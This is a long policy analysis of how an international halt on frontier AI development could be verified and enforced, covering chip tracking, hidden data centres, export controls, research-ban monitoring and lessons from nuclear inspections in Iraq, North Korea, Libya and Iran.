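Anthropic says that governments took decades to build the machinery and trust behind agreements such as INF, and that AI is developing too quickly to allow that much time. The history is less discouraging than this suggests. INF took about two years once talks resumed in 1985, and negotiators finished New START in about a year because they could adapt an existing system. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, so he recommends starting with a limited inspection system for AI that governments could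 expand quickly if they became more worried. The United States and China have not started one, so Anthropic's objection still applies.

Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a party that cheated alone could take the lead. Baker argues that inspectors could monitor the chips, and that with preparation, including secure ways to check chips without exposing private data, the main difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. His conclusion applies to large training runs. Monitoring chips would not help much against secret research or a method that needed few of them.

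Inspections would have to cover every country and company capable of frontier work. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with a 2022 inspection budget of about $150 million, so scale alone is not a convincing objection. A halt could also begin with the few companies near the frontier.

Goldstein argues that a pause would be infeasible without control over the companies that design and make AI chips. Supporters of a halt agree, but see the small number of these companies as an advantage. By contrast, makers of biological weapons need no equipment as specialised as an advanced chip factory.

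Goldstein thinks Beijing's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead in AI. China accepts international inspectors at chemical plants and some civilian nuclear sites, but it has never let American inspectors examine its nuclear forces. The best reason to think Beijing could change its position is that Moscow refused intrusive inspections for about four decades and then accepted them within a few years. Moscow changed course under a new leader who wanted to spend less on the arms race and no longer believed his generals' warnings about inspectors. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides must be open to a deal before it is worth working out how to enforce one. Better inspection technology could make it easier for Xi to accept a halt, but it would not give him a reason to want one.

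## Chips and data centres as means of inspection and pressure

In an enforced halt, inspectors could track AI chips to check that nobody was training a forbidden model, and the governments that control the supply could deny chips to a country that refused to join or broke the agreement. Tracking would work well for new chips and large data centres, but small hidden clusters would be hard to find. Denial has held China back, although American export controls have leaked badly and China has shown that it can retaliate.

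### From lithography machines to data centres

A frontier AI chip starts as a design, usually from an American company such as Nvidia. A factory prints the design onto silicon with lithography machines, the best of which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to draw the finest circuits. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep up with it. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro build these units into servers and sell them to data centres, directly or through distributors and resellers.

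| Stage | Who dominates it | Governments with the most control |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML makes all EUV machines | The Netherlands, and the United States through ASML's American parts |
| Fabrication | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it | South Korea and the United States |
| Packaging | TSMC, with no rival of similar scale | Taiwan |
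| Chip design | Nvidia's chips supply more than half of the world's AI computing power | The United States |
| Data centres | China has about 11% of AI computing capacity, Europe about 5% and the United States most of the rest | The host country |

The fabrication share is a June 2025 figure from the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and the Chinese and European shares of capacity are from *Compute Forecast*. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could stop all production of AI chips if they had to, because so few plants make the essential parts. They also think nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips.

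These bottlenecks may not last through a long halt. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China, so SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, relies on an older type of machine. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced working chips. If China eventually builds its own complete supply chain, other countries will no longer be able to deny it chips, and nobody will be able to track the world's chips without its help.

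### Tracking chips to their owners

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. Because it would track each chip individually, Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to bring new chips into monitored data centres even if an agreement set a very low limit on unmonitored clusters.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counts worldwide to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI has located far fewer chips than it has traced to owners. The data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites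 and used only public sources.

Governments could order companies to declare the rest, and AI Futures Project relies on this in Plan A. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments could declare. He estimates that the first verification hardware would cost several billion dollars, and that equipping a new data centre would add 0.1% to 1% to its price, or $10 million to $100 million for one that costs $10 billion. These are the planners' own estimates and leave out the cost of inspectors and intelligence work. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be a small part of what the industry spends on data centres.

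The remaining 1%, about 200,000 chips, matters more for a halt than for Plan A. Kokotajlo argues that a covert project with so few chips could not keep up with the declared projects, which would have far more computing power and would still be advancing. Under a halt, the declared projects would stop advancing, so a covert project would only have to pass a fixed level of capability. If 200,000 H100s ran at full speed in one place, they would exceed the MIRI draft's training ceiling in under an hour and a half. A cheat is unlikely to collect every undeclared chip in the world, but a halt still needs a more thorough search than a slowdown does.

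### Looking for hidden data centres

A large data centre is hard to disguise because it gives off a lot of heat. The table shows what an observer would see, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long each site would take to reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed.

| Size in H100s | What an observer would see | Time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 28 hours |
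| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 4 months |
| 16 | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |

Satellites can recognise sites of about 10,000 H100s and upwards, but such a site could break the limit in little more than a day. The 10,000 figure also rests on thin evidence from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that drew less. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the classifier was tested on buildings that nobody had tried to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined government could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

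Electricity records have a similar weakness, since they don't reliably distinguish smaller data centres from other buildings. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but so do many ordinary commercial buildings.

A hidden cluster would not wear out quickly either. In one American fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips, engineers replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, so anyone who hid enough chips before the agreement began could use them for years without buying spares. The initial declaration would therefore be the most important, and inspectors would have to check it mainly against sales records and the testimony of people who had worked with the chips.

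### Checking declared sites

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They designed the checks to stop smuggling, but suggest that export controls would also be a good place to test methods for an international agreement.

The most obvious check is to visit the site and compare serial numbers with the register, but a cheat could defeat this with replicas. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, they deceived inspectors with non-working replicas that carried the right labels and serial numbers. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on and verify each chip's identity using the cryptographic keys that manufacturers build into it.

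Visits are also expensive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but points out that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald describe three cheaper checks that could fill the gaps between visits:

- An auditor watches a live video tour and gives unpredictable instructions, to make it harder for the host to substitute AI-generated video.
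- The owner has to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours.
- A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply.

The timing check works because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server timing it. A slow answer is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the owner may have delayed it. Writing the software would cost less than $1 million, and running the network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The check fails if someone steals a chip's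 key or takes over the timing server, and it cannot locate chips that are in transit or in storage.

Under a treaty, each government would probably want to run its own timing servers, since neither would trust measurements from the other's companies. Plan A would eventually let each government shut off chips in the other's data centres. Engineers may be able to build such a switch, but Beijing would have to openly accept a kind of foreign control that it has already objected to. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained hidden tracking and remote shut-off functions.

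Military sites would probably get special treatment under a treaty, as they would under American law. In the If Anyone Builds It website's version of the draft treaty, *Article VII* lets the technical body adapt its checks to how sensitive a site is for national security.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have counted the chips still do not know what the chips are computing. The surest way to remove that doubt is to turn the chips off, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the last resort when other checks are inconclusive. An operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one place, and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. A government could therefore stop large training runs at declared sites with today's technology, if it was willing to lose the AI services that the same chips provide.

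Workload checks are meant to avoid that loss by showing that chips are only running existing models. In the most developed approach, recording devices copy all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, and the operator declares which program and inputs produced each output. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of the declared computations on a separate machine. An output that doesn't match suggests that the chips were doing something else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic where a cluster connects to the outside world, so that nobody has to install a trusted device in every server.

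With random sampling, inspectors need to rerun only a small share of the records. If they rerun one record in 1,000, an operator who falsifies 3,000 records has about a 5% chance of escaping detection (0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times). Hiding a large training run would probably require falsifying far more. But a matching output shows only that the operator declared the program honestly. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the program was a form of training, and the machine that reruns it might leak trade secrets or private conversations.

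*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that simpler checks, which measure only overall totals such as the compute used to train a model or the share of chips doing training, would not be enough to catch covert development. If so, a compute cap could not be enforced by counting alone.

These methods are at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that develops verification equipment, describes the firm's pilot on one rack of Nvidia servers. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a second test, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, outlines how engineers could add the equipment to existing data centres. A frontier data centre has thousands of racks, so early in a halt inspectors would probably have to rely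 on being on site and on switching chips off.

Some critics of Plan A object that this monitoring would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax similarly, by requiring factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. According to the article, the plan would probably raise chip prices by a few percent and make the industry one of the most tightly regulated in the country. Laptops and phones could be exempt, since by Plan A's estimate a cheater would have to link 5% to 10% of them worldwide to train one frontier model.

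The comparison is fair for rules that apply to a few factories and large data centres. It is less convincing for the MIRI draft, which would require a university or small company with more than 16 H100s to keep them at a monitored site. Plan A would also ban companies from training new open-weight models, which Astral Codex Ten concedes is a drawback.

### Export controls as a test of denial

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to protect its lead, and has not offered to lift the controls in exchange for a treaty. But the controls are the best available test of how well one country can keep chips from another.

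Export controls have made AI chips scarce in China. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would make no more than 200,000 that year. Nvidia sells millions. Still, leading Chinese models have usually been only months behind American ones, partly because Chinese companies have got around the controls in two ways.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that the American government does not know how well its export controls work. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has since concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest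 models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which was largely legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* reported in January 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was one of the largest customers of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, and ByteDance and other Chinese companies used much of the new capacity. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

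The Megaspeed affair shows how trade diplomacy can get in the way of enforcement. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to impose restrictions. That month Jensen Huang also resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. A president might treat evidence of cheating on a halt in the same way if it emerged during a promising trade negotiation.

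### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit remote access to advanced chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Suppliers also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely smuggling routes. American companies in those five countries are exempt if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre will not provide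 information about its customers, officials will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

The limit may hamper a frontier developer, but it is far too loose for a halt. With 750 H100s at full speed, a Chinese company could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in about 15 days without anyone needing a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that the department will decide applications case by case, so it could approve larger amounts.

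The rule may be more useful for tracking chips than for denying access to them. It requires data centres in many countries to find out who really owns their customers, and it applies to chips already installed abroad if their owners start renting them to Chinese companies. Malaysia's trade minister has separately said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. An international registry would need the same information. But the Commerce Department's export bureau has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would be enough.

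### China's counter-pressure and the limits of denial

China can deny the United States rare earths in return. It mines about 70% of the world's supply and refines about 90%. These metals go into strong magnets for cars, missiles and factory equipment, including the machines that make chips. When Beijing began to require export licences for some of them in April 2025, shortages stopped production at several foreign car factories within weeks. In October 2025 it announced much broader controls, which would have covered foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Beijing suspended the new controls for a year after Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

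The American government had therefore already given up one export control to get rare earths. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments later extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. American chip policy has also changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration published worldwide licensing rules, which the Trump administration never enforced and has since repealed. In January 2026 the Trump administration set terms for selling some advanced chips to China. Beijing has good reason to think it can outlast or bargain away any particular restriction.

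Denying China chips could still push it towards a deal. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to want one if it concludes that it cannot catch up, though he thinks it may go on believing for years that it can. But controls that smugglers can evade make a deal harder to verify. He points out that to prove it had stopped, the Chinese government would have to know where the smuggled chips in its country were. Otherwise both governments might want an agreement but fail to reach one because neither could rule out a secret project using those chips. He would therefore either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. Washington could also offer an amnesty for smuggled chips that China declared, though this would reward the smugglers' customers.

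Denying countries chips would probably work better if the United States and China already supported the halt. The largest market for smuggled chips would then disappear, and a third country that wanted to build frontier AI would have almost nowhere to buy the hardware. It would also have no equivalent of China's rare earths to retaliate with. Chip controls therefore seem much more useful for keeping other countries in a halt than for forcing China into one.

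### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

All these checks depend on an amount of computing power, and the amount a dangerous task requires keeps falling. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

Suppose a secret project needs 10,000 H100s today to run a large team of AI agents that do AI research. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips, which would not reduce the number of H100s needed. Astral Codex Ten puts the fall in the price of computing power at 30% a year, which leaves about a ninefold annual reduction in the number needed. At that rate, the project would need about 1,100 H100s after one year and 120 after two. By then, it would take up little more than a shipping container instead of a building that satellites can recognise.

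Epoch AI measures the cost of using AI, not the compute needed to train it, so the example does not apply directly to a limit on training. The example also overstates how far costs would fall under a halt, because much of the saving comes from newly trained models that are smaller but just as capable, and a halt would prevent most of that training. Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits. The estimates cited earlier for training compute range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction a year, which is too wide a range to predict how long a fixed ceiling would remain useful.

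Cheats may also learn to divide a training run among many small sites. The chips in a run normally share a building because they exchange huge amounts of data over very fast connections. Researchers have developed methods that exchange much less. The largest successful run of this kind has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten, but if the methods improve, inspectors would have to look for a hundred small sites instead of one large one.

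The two governments could respond by lowering the agreement's limits every year or two. Each reduction would need both governments' approval, bring more owners under inspection, and require inspectors to look for clusters that are harder to find. The alternative is to slow the research that makes AI more efficient.

### Verifying a ban on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published by Aaron Scher of MIRI in June 2026, lists 28 methods for checking such a ban, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight H100 chips. Researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. The MIRI draft would let anyone own twice that many without declaring them.

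The task is less hopeless because a secret group would eventually want a large cluster. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations bring their full benefit only at scale. Inspectors could examine the code used for any training on declared clusters and refuse to approve methods that nobody had published before the halt, so the group could use its discoveries only on chips it had hidden. Few people can advance the frontier, so governments would also know roughly whom to watch.

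The methods differ greatly in how much they would intrude.

| Method | How it would work | Who would bear the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Governments pay and protect people who report secret projects, and could offer asylum to their families | Almost nobody |
| Automated code review | An AI system reads a company's research code and reports only likely violations | AI companies, which would fear for their secrets |
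| Resident auditors | Full-time inspectors work inside AI companies, as they do in American nuclear power plants | AI companies and their staff |
| Interviews and search warrants | Inspectors question researchers and, with a judge's approval, search their homes and computers | Researchers, including innocent ones |
| Monitoring of AI use | Software reads what people ask AI systems, and the answers, for signs of forbidden research | Everyone who uses AI |

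Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects, and automated checks the best way to monitor declared companies. Whistleblower programmes and intelligence work already exist. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The automated checks still need development, and companies would have to prove to foreign inspectors that the software had examined everything.

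His list also includes lie detectors, sting operations, monitoring software on researchers' computers, and secure, phone-free offices. He warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger seems greatest in China, where courts offer little protection, but an American government could also misuse a power to search the home of anyone who knows how to train a model. Astral Codex Ten's comparison with medicines does not answer this concern, because Plan A regulates chips and would make AI research public. The research ban is the part of the MIRI draft closest to what critics mean by a surveillance state.

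A ban might still achieve a lot with modest enforcement, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that it would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. At the threefold annual rate, algorithms would close the draft's gap between forbidden and unmonitored training in about four years. If progress fell in proportion to effort, that would take more than 40 years. The real delay would probably be shorter, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

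The calculation also assumes that people do the research. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so the government running it would have fewer potential whistleblowers to worry about. Inspectors could monitor AI systems much more closely than they could decently monitor people, but only on chips they had found. If a halt came before AI systems could do the research, governments could rely more on people to obey the law and report those who don't. Once AI systems could do it, governments would have to find nearly every capable cluster, including ones small enough to fit in an ordinary office.

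## Enforcement against countries that refuse or cheat

The United States and China could probably stop a small country from building forbidden AI if they both wanted to. Penalties would work less well against a middle power that already owned many chips, and they could not force the United States or China to comply. Campaigns against secret nuclear programmes have succeeded only sometimes, and most took years, which would be too long for an AI agreement.

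### The ladder in the draft treaties

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, enforcement begins with a complaint. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the responses get harsher:

1. The Executive Council requires extra monitoring, or orders the country to give up AI hardware.
2. Members restrict trade, assets and visas, and appeal to the UN Security Council.
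3. Members sabotage the project with cyberattacks or seize its chips.
4. As a last resort, members destroy the data centres.

A country that never joined would already be unable to buy AI chips from members. In a post about such countries, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, also suggests banning imports of their AI services and threatening to arrest researchers who move there to continue forbidden work. It suggests rewards for joining too, including use of members' computing clusters and help with monitoring costs.

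The draft calls the third and fourth steps "Protective Actions". Any member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence may take them on its own judgement. In an emergency, it may skip the earlier steps. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not seek territory or regime change. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

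This makes it easier to bomb a suspected site than to inspect it, because every Council member must consent to a surprise inspection. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem. Its 15-member council approves inspections by majority vote, so a suspect cannot block one alone. That rule seems better because it would give an innocent country a chance to clear itself before anyone attacked it.

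Arms-control treaties usually leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it because they think only a credible threat would deter a leader who wrongly expects to benefit from superintelligence. They also think a treaty that mentions force can limit it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that members should make the threat clear, so that nobody miscalculates and members never have to carry it out. If a country pressed ahead anyway, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept even a war, because they believe the alternative is human extinction.

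These reasons are sound if a forbidden project would kill everyone. But in the website's version, any unauthorised training run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A run just above 10²⁴ FLOP might cost around a million dollars and produce a model weaker than many that already exist. Few governments would risk a war over such a run, and a country that guessed this might not take the threat seriously.

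### What happened to four nuclear programmes

| Case | How others found out | What they did | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel suspected a reactor that was under inspection | Israel bombed it | One raid | The reactor was gone, but a larger secret programme followed |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Inspectors, a defector and Iraqi documents | Sanctions, inspections, bombing, invasion | 12 years | Iraq disarmed, but the United States invaded anyway |
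| North Korea | Inspectors' samples and American satellite images | Threats, aid, sanctions | 14 years from discovery to first test | Failure |
| Libya | Intelligence on its suppliers | Sanctions, secret talks, seizure of a shipment | Nine months of talks, after years of sanctions | Success |
| Iran | An exile group, then inspectors and spies | Sanctions, sabotage, a deal, war | 24 years so far | Unresolved |

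Israel's raid destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in minutes. Historians still disagree about whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb, because Saddam Hussein responded with a much bigger secret effort to enrich uranium. International inspectors regularly visited the complex that had housed the reactor during the 1980s and did not detect the enrichment effort.

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors powers that no AI inspectorate is likely to get. They could go almost anywhere and destroy what they found, while UN sanctions blocked most of Iraq's oil exports. Even so, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph equipment for enriching uranium, and officials once held a team in a car park for four days to get back documents the team had taken. The inspectors took apart the nuclear programme within a few years, but Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons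 until 1995.

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and stayed away for almost four years. Without inspections, the US government became convinced that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programmes. It invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing as a precedent for Protective Actions. The episode is also a warning that a country that has disarmed may be unable to prove it once inspectors have gone.

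Inspectors caught North Korea cheating early, in 1992, when their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. It refused a special inspection, and the United States considered bombing its reactor in 1994, but South Korea's capital, Seoul, was within range of thousands of North Korean guns. A deal that year froze the plutonium programme for eight years but collapsed after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, but North Korea now has dozens of warheads, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

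The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls North Korea and Iran "good historical examples" of how to deal with countries that refuse or cheat. North Korea is a doubtful example, and the team concedes that the penalties did not stop it.

Libya is the clearest success. Muammar Gaddafi was buying enrichment equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which Western spies had penetrated. He opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, and that October they intercepted a ship carrying parts for his nuclear programme. In December he gave up the programme in return for better relations. But he was far from having a bomb, and much of the equipment was still in boxes. In 2011 rebels overthrew him with help from NATO aircraft, then killed him. North Korea's government has cited his fate as a reason to keep its weapons, and a leader asked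 to give up AI chips might draw the same conclusion.

### Iran from the 2015 deal to the war of 2026

An exile group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. The Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, and around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, but the programme continued. The 2015 deal limited it much more effectively. Iran shipped out almost all of its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

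By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on 13 June (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*), but Israel started bombing that morning. The United States joined nine days later. Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from a few months to two years.

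Inspections recovered briefly, and by November 2025 inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told its board (IAEA (2025)). A second war began in February 2026. During a ceasefire that June, Grossi said that inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)), but fighting resumed two weeks later. In September inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but had no access to other facilities, and the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is.

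Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. The American and European governments reply that no technical or safety reason prevents inspectors from returning, in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They may be right about the law, but Iran has an obvious reason not to tell its attackers where its uranium is.

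Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as evidence that this kind of enforcement has "worked before". Iran is not known to have built a nuclear bomb, so they may still be proved right. But the strike left inspectors unable to monitor Iran's uranium, and it did not prevent a second war, in which Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed. After that war, a government might doubt the draft's promise that Protective Actions will never aim at regime change.

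Diplomacy also delayed the response. The board had a legal duty to report Iran's breach to the Security Council, but it put this off at five meetings to give Iran more time, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It reported the breach in September 2026, 15 months after the finding. In Gan's example, a country that cheats on an AI halt needs at most 12 months to catch up with the leader, so with a similar delay, the leader could lose its lead before the Security Council received the complaint.

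A forbidden AI project would in some ways be easier to bomb than Iran's nuclear programme. Iran put centrifuges under a mountain, but the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily. Chips are also harder to move. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium would fit in a few vehicles, while 10,000 H100s in their servers weigh more than 160 tonnes. A country that lost its chips could not easily replace them if the major producers refused to sell. But a finished model fits on a few hard drives, and copies could survive anywhere. An attack would therefore have to come before the training run finished, when the evidence of a violation would be weakest.

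### Small states and middle powers

A small state is the easiest defector to stop. It would probably have few chips and no way to make more, and if Washington and Beijing agreed, it would have no powerful protector, as North Korea has had in China. Cutting off its chip supply might be enough without any threat of force. The larger danger is that a member of the agreement might hide its own project there, or that a few leading researchers might move there. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects both. Small states would also become harder to control as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a dangerous project needed.

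A middle power with a large data-centre industry, such as the United Arab Emirates, India or France, is a harder case because it already has enough chips for a forbidden training run. The MIRI team expects wear and obsolescence to reduce the stock of chips in a country that stays outside the agreement. That would take years, since chips seldom fail, and obsolescence matters less if nobody else is allowed to train better models.

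Sanctions on a middle power would also hurt the countries imposing them. Some middle powers could retaliate. The Netherlands and South Korea, for example, make equipment and memory that everyone else's chips depend on. India and France have nuclear weapons, and France is also an American ally, so a threat to bomb its data centres would not be credible.

The team therefore considers it vital that countries with many chips join early, and relies mainly on trade and access to AI to persuade them. This seems realistic, because most of these countries depend heavily on the United States, China or both. American companies also own or supply many of the largest data centres abroad, so the US government could order some of them to shut down without attacking anyone. But a middle power that knew how much its membership mattered could demand large concessions for joining.

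If the members failed to stop such a country, the halt might collapse. The MIRI team warns that governments with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted that anyone could stop an outsider. One determined middle power could then end the halt without overtaking the United States or China.

### Why nobody can force the United States or China

None of the four countries had a nuclear weapon when it was bombed or made to disarm, and nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since its first test. The nearest precedent for attacking a great power's programme is from 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about joint action. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

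Countries with nuclear weapons can still be attacked. India and Pakistan bombed each other in May 2025, and Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian long-range bombers that June. But these attacks did not make any of the three nuclear powers give up a programme it considered vital.

Suppose American leaders think that a Chinese training run has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and that a strike has a 50% chance of stopping it. The strike would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If they consider nuclear war equally bad, striking makes sense only if it raises the risk of nuclear war by less than ten points. Leaders who put the danger from the training run at 2% would accept an increase of less than one point. Those who think extinction is far worse than nuclear war would accept more. A threat to strike is therefore most believable from leaders who deeply fear AI, and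 hardly believable from a president who calls the danger a hoax.

Sanctions are a weak tool against a country as large as China. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, and Russia kept fighting in Ukraine for years. China's economy is more than eight times as large as Russia's, and China can retaliate by cutting off rare earth exports. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, either could also block a finding against itself.

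The main deterrent to cheating by either power is that the other would resume development. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow worked the same way, but responses to violations were slow. The United States, for example, stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after accusing Russia of breaking it. Under an AI halt, the response would have to come within months, and each power would have to believe that the other was ready to restart.

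The MIRI draft makes it difficult to respond to cheating by restarting AI development, which is not among the remedies it lists. If China cheated, the withdrawal rule would require the United States to give up or disable its large clusters before it could lawfully restart. The United States would probably ignore the rule, but if victims of cheating are expected to break the treaty, each side has a reason to accuse the other of having cheated first. The draft could instead let either power suspend its obligations once inspectors had confirmed a serious violation.

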